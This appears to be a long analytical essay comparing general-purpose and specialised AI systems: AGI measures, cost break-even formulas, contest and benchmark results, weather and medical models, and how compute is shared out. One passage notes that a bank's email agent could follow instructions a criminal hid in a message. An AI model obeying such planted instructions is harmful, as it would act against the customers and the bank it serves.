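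Chollet's measure of intelligence leaves out computation, time, energy and the risks of learning by trial and error, though he suggests ways to add them. It also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The ARC-AGI tests approximate the idea with puzzles that the test-taker shouldn't have seen. ARC-AGI-3 uses simple turn-based games without instructions and compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

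A test like this can't measure priors and experience directly. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. This would raise the model's test score but lower its intelligence under Chollet's formula. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened, perhaps by accident, with the first two ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code.

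Skill at one type of puzzle may also fail to carry over to another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that puzzle tests might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Better surrounding software might have helped the model, but the gap is very large.

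Counting actions also ignores the cost of thinking between them. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. At the foundation's rates, that would have paid human testers to complete roughly 1,000 games. The foundation doesn't consider Astra's result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which much real work lacks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people.

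| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for each ability are more useful than the total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have to relearn a customer's preferences in every conversation. The weights are debatable, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

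Their measure uses examples in English and leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out professional know-how and economic value, so a rising score wouldn't necessarily mean rising revenue. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that existing measures miss parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. Legg's recent proposal is much more practical than his 2007 formula. According to The Decoder, a system would have to pass tests of all typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would spend months looking for weak points.

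### When one general model is cheaper

Suppose a general model costs F to build and a to adapt to each task, while a separate narrow system costs S per task. For n tasks, the general route costs F + n × a and the narrow route costs n × S. If the results are equally good, the general route is cheaper when:

n > F ÷ (S − a)

With F at $1 billion, S at $5 million and a at $1 million, the two routes cost the same at 250 tasks.

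| Number of tasks | General route | Separate narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.05 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 250 | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | $5 billion |

F has to cover all the research behind the model as well as its final training run. If we use the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, the break-even point rises to 1,025 tasks. That still seems within reach for Anthropic, which has thousands of large customers, though several of them may want the same task. F also recurs whenever a developer replaces its general model. If that happens every year for four years, while a narrow system lasts the whole time, the break-even point rises from the original 250 tasks to 1,000, or to 4,000 if each new model also has to be adapted to each task again.

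Running costs can matter even more. Let d be the extra cost of running the general model on one task over the system's lifetime. The condition becomes:

n > F ÷ (S − a − d)

Suppose the general model costs 1 cent per request and the narrow system costs a tenth of a cent. If each task receives 200 million requests, the general model costs $1.8 million more per task to run, and the break-even point rises from 250 tasks to 455. At a billion requests per task, it costs $9 million more to run, which exceeds the $4 million saved on development, so the general model never becomes cheaper, however many tasks it handles.

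The same formula can account for differences in quality. If the narrow system's better results are worth another $1 million per task, the break-even point in the 200-million-request case rises from 455 to 834 tasks. If the general model's results are better by the same amount, the break-even point falls to 313 tasks. How often each kind of system does better in practice has changed quickly.

The formula understates one advantage of a general model because it assumes that somebody would otherwise build all the narrow systems. Suppose 100 tasks are worth $10 million each and 1,000 more are worth only $2 million each. Nobody would spend $5 million on a narrow system for a $2 million task, so narrow systems would do only the 100 larger tasks, for a gain of $500 million. A general model could do all 1,100, for a gain of $900 million after the costs of the model and the adaptations, even though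 narrow systems make sense for only 100 tasks, far fewer than 250.

A business that wants help with one task doesn't face F. Once a developer has built the model, the business compares the price of using and adapting it with the cost of its own system. But adaptation can take a lot of work. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes preparing an open general model for a contest with limited hardware and no internet access. The work included removing parts of the model, storing the rest at lower precision and training it on records of its own attempts. The adapted model scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

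### The Bitter Lesson and transfer

Much of the technical case for general methods comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes it as computation gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

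Anyone selling a product cares how long an advantage from built-in knowledge lasts. Suppose a team's knowledge of its field improves its system as much as four times the compute would. A rival without that knowledge needs a little over five years to catch up if its budget stays flat and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, but only one year if it quadruples its compute annually. Building in knowledge can therefore make sense for an application that has to work next spring but be a mistake for a ten-year research program.

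Sutton's argument supports general methods, but it doesn't show that one model should do many tasks. Deep Blue, one of his examples of success, could only play chess. AlphaFold 2 fits his argument only partly, because DeepMind combined large-scale learning with a design that reflects the geometry of proteins. More computation also isn't enough without a method that can use it. Larger pretraining runs improved scores on ARC-AGI-1 very little before developers found ways for models to reason at length before answering.

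The case for a general model depends on transfer, which happens when learning one task helps with another. In 2016, Google researchers trained a single network to translate between several pairs of languages. It could then translate between Japanese and Korean, although its training examples had only paired each of those languages with English.

Transfer can also be harmful. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019), Naveen Arivazhagan and colleagues trained one model on 103 languages. Translation improved for languages with few examples but got worse for languages with plenty, because the languages shared the model's limited capacity. A larger model reduced these losses. This is one way that growing compute can favour generality, since a larger model can learn more tasks with less loss of skill at each.

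Transfer also determines *a* in the break-even formula. If every task needed its own data and training from scratch, *a* would be nearly as large as *S*, and a general model would be an expensive bundle of narrow ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that transfer in today's reasoning models is limited. They do well in fields where they have enough knowledge and training can give exact feedback, but poorly in unfamiliar ones. The paper considers human reasoning, by contrast, independent of such knowledge. That seems overstated, since a chemist reasons better about chemistry than a lawyer does. Astra's success at unfamiliar games a few months later also weakens the argument that transfer is limited, though those games give clearer feedback than many jobs do.

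### Why narrow work continues

Narrow systems are easier to test than general-purpose ones. If a system makes no mistakes in N independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3 ÷ N. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing a general-purpose system to that standard on each of 250 tasks takes about 750,000 trials, and the developer may have to repeat them whenever it changes the model. The developer also can't test the system on tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

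A narrow system can also fail in fewer ways. A fraud detector returns a number between 0 and 1, so a bank can decide in advance what to do with every possible score. A general agent with access to the bank's email could send a customer the wrong document, or follow instructions a criminal has hidden in a message. The bank can restrict what the agent may do, but each restriction makes the deployed system narrower, even if the model inside it stays general.

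Narrow systems suit simple, frequent tasks because they need less computation and respond faster. A phone that listens for its owner's wake phrase has to do so all day on a small battery, and general knowledge wouldn't help it detect the phrase. A factory camera system that checks a thousand bottles a minute can't spend several seconds running a large model on each one.

General systems can also build narrow ones. In another ARC Prize Foundation test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. If agents like this cut the cost of a narrow system from $5 million to $2 million, the break-even point in the original example would rise from 250 tasks to 1,000. Companies would have less reason to use a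 general model directly for each task, but they would need one to build the cheaper narrow systems.

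## Where general systems have overtaken specialised ones

A general model that costs less than a set of narrow systems may still be a poor choice if it does the work worse. Programming contests allow an unusually direct comparison, because OpenAI prepared one model specially for them and later tested a general model on the same problems.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) begins with o1, the first model the company trained to reason at length before answering. To compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit.

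An IOI problem has several subtasks that earn points separately. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, along with random test inputs. A procedure then grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them and ranked the groups by a learned measure of quality, with penalties for failed tests. Engineers had tuned the penalties on earlier years' problems. The system could submit 50 programs per problem, the same limit as human contestants, and it started with the hardest subtasks.

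In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a general reasoning model. For each whole problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. These submissions scored 396, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work. For hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' answers.

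OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess players are rated.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised version of the o1 model with o3, a later general-purpose model. Specialising o1 for programming contests raised its CodeForces rating by 541 points, from 1,673 to 2,214. About three quarters of that gain came from a hand-built procedure for choosing which of the model's many candidate solutions to submit, and the rest came from further training. Replacing o1 with o3 raised the rating by 1,051 points, to 2,724, without a hand-built procedure.

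OpenAI's experiment shows how quickly the work on o1-ioi lost its value. A company that had built a product around its hand-built selection procedure would have had the best system for only a few months. The experiment doesn't show that generality itself was an advantage, because OpenAI trained o3 later and with much more compute. OpenAI also gives no score for o3 with the selection procedure, which might have helped o3 too. Similar procedures were still useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups.

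### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, three on each of two days, and contestants get 4.5 hours per day. They write a proof for each problem, worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to guide a program that makes geometric deductions. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The two systems solved four problems and finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the computation took two to three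 days, far longer than the students were allowed.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models read the same problem statements as the students and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher than OpenAI's model, according to Scientific American.

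OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, with no special training for the IMO. The Decoder reported criticism that the company had disclosed too little about the model's design, training data and cost for outsiders to judge the result. Google tailored its model more. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how the company trained it on theorem-proving data and gave it past solutions and hints about IMO problems.

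Ordinary commercial models were much weaker. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly written contests so that they can't have seen the answers, found that these models scored below 40% on the same IMO. But in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang got gold-medal performance from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 by having the model write a proof, then repeatedly look for mistakes and revise it.

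In 2026 AI systems earned perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), scored the full 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students did as well, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

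### How specialised the 2026 systems were

Xiaohongshu earned its perfect score with a general model that had a lot of special preparation. The model's family handles text, images, video and audio, but the company entered a separate branch of it, according to van Weelie (2026) in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*. Purpose-built software directed the branch to write proofs recursively and use tools to evaluate and improve them. Xiaohongshu released a different version in August.

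Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA specialised their system further and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. They made two specialist versions of a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained one on about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and correcting proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. In the contest, the general model and both specialists wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round, and the specialists judged them. If no proof won all 16 judgments, the system revised the best ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The run took about 4,800 GPU-hours and generated 2.3 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

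Anthropic got a better result without a contest-specific system. It asked Claude Opus 5 four times for a rigorous proof of each 2026 problem, without tools or surrounding software. Three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six that Anthropic had picked for them in advance. Each proof could use at most 256,000 tokens, so one attempt at the whole contest used at most about 1.5 million, apart from a retry. NVIDIA's system used over a thousand times as many. Tokens from different models don't cost the same, and Anthropic's attempt wasn't an official entry, but the result is strong evidence that a contest-specific system was no longer necessary.

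The trend towards general systems is clearer in software than in training, because a model that enters a mathematics contest without special software may still have trained on a great deal of contest mathematics. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested the same models on the 2026 problems with different software. With AutoFyn, a system for long tasks, the open model GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0. Claude Fable 5 got full marks both with AutoFyn and in its developer's ordinary coding agent. Stronger models seem to need less help from the software they run in.

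The software is also becoming less specialised. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a single workflow of solving, reviewing and revising for contests in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Using this workflow, the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 IMO, IOI and physics olympiad. The workflow also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which contains university contest problems with proofs that Lean can check. General models can now also do formal proof, which was AlphaProof's speciality in 2024.

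NVIDIA's experiments are the best evidence on whether specialised training still helps, because both specialists came from the same general model. Moshkov and colleagues tested each version alone on 30 difficult problems worth 210 points in total, having it write, judge and revise its own proofs.

| Version | After one round | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 34 | 162 |
| Specialist trained on worked examples | 70 | 165 |
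| Specialist trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 188 |

The first column counts only proofs that the system itself accepted, while the second also includes its best guesses for the remaining problems. The specialist trained on worked examples had twice the general model's score after one round, but its lead had shrunk to three points by the end, so specialisation mostly saved time in its case. The other specialist kept a lead of 18 points, or 11%, which is useful but much smaller than the year-to-year gains from new general models.

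### Medicine and finance

General language models can outperform those built for a particular field, although businesses once had good reason to expect the opposite. In 2023 Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, trained on general text and a slightly larger amount of financial text. Within months, Xianzhi Li and colleagues reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) that GPT-4, a general model, correctly answered about 76% of questions in conversations about financial reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

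In medicine, a general model with a hand-built procedure first beat a specialised model, and a newer general model then made the procedure unnecessary, as o3 did in programming. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% in 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, a general model, using a procedure called Medprompt, which showed the model similar solved questions and combined several of its answers. In 2024 they reported that OpenAI's newer o1-preview scored about 96% without Medprompt.

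The general model in these comparisons had the advantage of being newer and probably much larger. Daniel Jeong and colleagues removed that advantage in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. When the prompt included three solved examples, the medical language models did better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%, with no clear difference in the rest.

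Specialisation can still work well for small models. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, a medical version of its open model Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% on MedQA, while the general model it was built from scored about 75%. Google said this was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a far larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers may find a small specialised model more useful than a better one that is too large to run there.

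Frontier general models outperformed specialised medical assistants in the most direct recent test. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants sold to doctors. They used 1,000 items from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. These benchmarks don't measure everything a doctor wants from such a tool, such as links to reliable guidelines. The clinical assistants may also contain older general models, in which case the test partly compared old models with new ones.

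General models haven't mastered medicine either. On HealthBench Professional, a more demanding test, Anthropic reports scores of 59.8 for Claude Opus 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for Claude Mythos 5. A good medical system could score higher, but the comparison includes no medical models.

### Hurricanes

Specialised AI now clearly outperforms earlier models at hurricane forecasting. Forecasters used to need coarse models of the whole atmosphere to predict where a storm would go, and detailed local models to predict how strong it would get. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model that does both. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

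DeepMind's model has also done well in live forecasting, where nobody knows the outcome in advance. Up to September 6, 2026, it predicted the paths of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the margin was as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead.

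*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. The official forecasts are at a disadvantage partly because forecasters deliberately change their predictions gradually. They give up some accuracy to keep the forecasts steady, because a county that has started an evacuation can't reverse it every six hours. DeepMind's model had by far the smallest errors for Hurricane Lowell in September, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones.

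DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, an older method that combines the best-performing models and corrects their biases.

For Hurricane Isaias in October, conventional models, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere, predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location. One storm proves little, but the model was also more accurate than the official track forecasts over the whole season.

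James Franklin, who compiled the season's figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, both co-wrote DeepMind's paper, so an independent count would be useful. Anyone with the archived forecasts can make one, because the actual paths of storms are public.

Another AI model's results suggest why DeepMind's storm records matter. The European weather center's AI model predicted the paths of storms very well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than using averages from past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third in tests on the 2025 season. Even within this specialised field, learning the weather in general was evidently not enough to predict how strong a hurricane would get, and a model needed training or correction for that narrower task.

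All these systems are weather models, so the results don't measure how well a chatbot would forecast the weather. A chatbot can explain a forecast, but it would have to run a weather model to calculate one from raw atmospheric data.

### Proteins, DNA and algorithms

Similarly, in biology, systems built for one science are replacing even narrower ones. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Josh Abramson and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules correctly in about 76% of 428 test cases, compared with 52% for Vina, a standard program for that job. Vina had the advantage of starting from the protein's measured shape.

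DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which Žiga Avsec and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts many aspects of how cells use it, such as which genes are active. Biologists had separate models for several of these predictions, and AlphaGenome beat the best of them in 22 of 24 tests. It is general by the standards of genetics, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing text.

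In the search for faster algorithms, AlphaEvolve, a system based on general models, has overtaken the specialised AlphaTensor. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, looked only for ways to multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, in fewer steps. AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs, runs the programs and keeps the ones that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best known method, from 1969, needed 49, and AlphaTensor had improved on it only for a special kind of arithmetic. AlphaEvolve has also worked on data centre scheduling and chip design, which AlphaTensor couldn't do.

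### Other explanations for the general models' lead

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of generality. OpenAI's o3 was newer than o1-ioi, and GPT-4 came from a company with a far larger research budget for language models than Bloomberg's. When researchers held the starting model constant, specialised training clearly helped Nemotron and MedGemma, but not most of the medical models that Jeong tested. Otherwise, newer general models have mostly overtaken specialised ones, so these finished systems fit the pattern that Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" describes for methods.

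When next year's general model beats this year's specialist, the gain may come from breadth or from a bigger budget. The cause matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to research, since a specialist with the same budget might have done better still. A company that only uses the models, such as a bank, has less reason to care because it gets the better model either way.

Another complication is that a model's score can depend heavily on the ordinary software around it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on Chartography, a set of questions about specialised charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts. The model scored 29.6% when it had only the image, and 83.0% when it could crop the image and run its own code. This problem doesn't affect Opus 5's IMO result, because the model had no tools.

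Leaked answers could also give general models an unfair lead, since developers train them on much of the public internet. MedQA has been public for years, so its scores are somewhat suspect. OpenAI's test of o3 on the IOI is more trustworthy. Although o3 took the test after the contest, the contest took place after the cutoff for o3's training data, and a search found no copies of the problems. Tests on new contests and live hurricane seasons are more trustworthy still.

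### When each kind wins

The kind of data a task uses seems to matter most. General models are strongest where the problem and the answer are both words, mathematics or code, because their training data contains huge amounts of all three. DeepMind's weather model instead works with quantities such as wind and pressure across the globe. A chatbot's training data may include many newspaper articles about hurricanes but none of the measurements needed to predict one.

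Exact feedback helps general models when they are being used as well as in training, because a model can try again if a program fails its tests or Lean rejects a proof. A hurricane forecast is easy to check five days later, which helps developers train the next model but doesn't help forecasters choose between today's predictions.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than proofs in Lean. NVIDIA's own judges and a separate panel of AI models both estimated that its IMO entry deserved about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30; the AI judges had given too much credit to proofs of two problems. As a judge in a later test, the general version of Nemotron accepted 32% of incorrect proofs, while the specialist trained on worked examples accepted 4.5%. The specialist also rejected more than two thirds of the correct proofs, which was acceptable because the system could keep revising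 them.

A user's tolerance for errors also matters. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,235 tasks from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. A typical task had 56 criteria for success. Opus 5 met 94% of the criteria overall, but met every criterion on only 24% of the tasks. In Harvey's own test on tasks it had kept private, the model again met 94% of the criteria but got only 12% of the tasks completely right. Meeting 94% of the criteria may be enough for a lawyer who plans to revise a draft, but a firm that wants to send documents to a court without reading them would need a much more reliable system. Anthropic's results don't show whether a specialised legal model would be reliable enough.

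DeepMind's specialised weather model also takes little computing power to run. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can run 1,000 different scenarios for each storm and see how likely the rare, dangerous ones are.

Cheap general models are eroding the cost advantage of specialised systems on text-based work. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-agent company Cline, reports that a DeepSeek model scored 30 points on the 2026 IMO at a cost of 12 cents. NVIDIA's system, which used 4,800 GPU-hours, got the same score. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much to run as the DeepSeek model. Cline graded the answers unofficially, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but a specialised system would have to be extremely cheap to compete.

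Some users won't have to choose between general and specialised systems. DeepMind has published its weather models, including a small one that anyone can run in a free online notebook. A general agent could run that model to predict a storm's path, then use the result to work out which of a shipping company's vessels should change course.

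## How far the field has turned to general-purpose systems

General models now do most work with words, mathematics and code better than specialised systems, but the field could still be spending most of its resources on specialised ones. Nobody publishes a breakdown of AI research spending by general and specialised work. Compute, organisations' stated aims and the topics of papers each provide partial evidence of the split, and they don't match very well.

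### Who uses the compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers with the most resources probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | The power capacity it published |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo about its rival, and the size of an Amazon data center in Indiana |
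| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its two data centers in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates from mid-2025 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world total, depending on how long new chips take to install. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory had roughly another 15%. Hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add as much as another 5%. The five developers' combined share was therefore roughly 35% to 50%.

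Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest but lists the likely users. Some are smaller developers of language models and companies that run models anyone can download. Others work on images, sound, biology or robotics, or on recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. If recommender systems still took half of Meta's chips at the end of 2025, they used about as much compute as all of Anthropic. It is also hard to separate general-purpose systems from narrow ones. Meta's recommender systems, for example, are large transformers, the same kind of network as a chatbot, but trained for one narrow purpose.

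The five developers' share is also a poor estimate of the general-purpose share because it leaves out other users of general-purpose systems, such as a law firm running a DeepSeek model on rented chips, and counts specialized systems such as DeepMind's weather and protein models. General-purpose systems could easily account for more than half of the world's AI compute, but nobody has the data to say how much more. The estimate also combines research with inference, so it would overstate the general-purpose share of research compute if chatbots need more inference than other systems do.

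The direction of change is clearer. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold during 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share rose by about a third. Meta also moved towards frontier work late that year, when Mark Zuckerberg promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

### Counting AGI projects

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects that aimed to build AGI, up from 70 in 2017. Thirteen projects had stopped in that time and 15 new ones had appeared. The original 2017 count, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), was only 45. The 2020 survey revised it to 70 after searching new places, such as a database of startups and the code-sharing site GitHub, so the 60% increase between the two published counts mostly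 reflects the wider search.

A count of projects can be a poor measure of resources. The largest projects, which included DeepMind and OpenAI, had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, but each counted once. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out groups working on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey individually. A laboratory that built a very general model without mentioning AGI would therefore not appear. The survey made a separate list of groups that said they were working on AGI but showed no other sign of it.

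Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since 2020. Investment figures suggest that funding changed far more than the number of projects. PitchBook's *2024 Emerging Space Brief AGI Research* (2024) tracks venture capital deals in AGI research from 2018 to 2024. Their total value was $66.5 million in one of those years and more than $16 billion in another. A few very large deals can produce a jump like that, so it is weak evidence of how many people had turned to AGI.

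### What the largest companies say they want

DeepMind's aim has changed least. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that when Google bought the company in 2014, the agreement included continued research into general AI. In 2010, Ben Goertzel couldn't find $25 million for such research.

OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. Its 2018 charter narrowed the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. According to Aguirre, OpenAI's recent documents describe the mission as building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI could have fulfilled the 2018 mission by helping others build AGI well, but the newer one requires it to build AGI itself.

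Meta changed course the most. It opened an AI research laboratory in 2013, but its business depended on AI mainly for feeds and advertising. In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence, and in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, was in sight. By then Meta had renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. This is better evidence of a turn to general-purpose systems than anything DeepMind has said, because Meta could have used the same chips for feeds and advertising, a narrow use that was already large and profitable.

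Companies can state an aim without funding work towards it, and the terms they use change with fashion. Dario Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* describes AGI as the almost universal goal of AI companies until then, but raises the possibility that they are about to drop the word. If they do, a survey of stated aims would show a retreat from generality even if research budgets stayed the same.

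### What researchers publish

Papers give a longer and more detailed record. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading conferences on machine learning, language and computer vision. It uses software to extract keywords and counts the papers whose keywords include "language model".

| Year | Language-model papers | All papers | Share |
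|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under 340 | 8,733 | under 4% |
| 2023 | 944 | 12,121 | 8% |
| 2025 | 3,720 | 19,800 | 19% |

The share rose about fivefold in three years. Over the same period, papers on image and video generators based on diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, grew from about 128 to 2,101. Work on reinforcement learning grew steadily. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers over 100,000 papers from 22 conferences and reports a similar pattern. Work on language models' reasoning and long documents grew quickly, while machine translation, once a field with its own systems, was flat or shrinking.

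The share depends heavily on which papers are counted. At the 2025 meeting of ACL, the main conference on language processing, Khanbayov and Kurban found 447 papers with the exact label "large language models", about 10% of the total. But *LLLMs* (2025) puts the share of ACL papers related to such models at over 75% by late 2024. A paper on how well chatbots summarise medical notes, for example, might not get the label but is certainly related. The change also reaches beyond language processing. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024 and found that language models had shifted research priorities in many fields.

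Under a broad definition, the share is high in machine learning too. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) classifies 2,260 of the 5,410 posters (42%) at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as work on language models or other foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. The post doesn't explain how it classified them, so the figure is only a rough guide.

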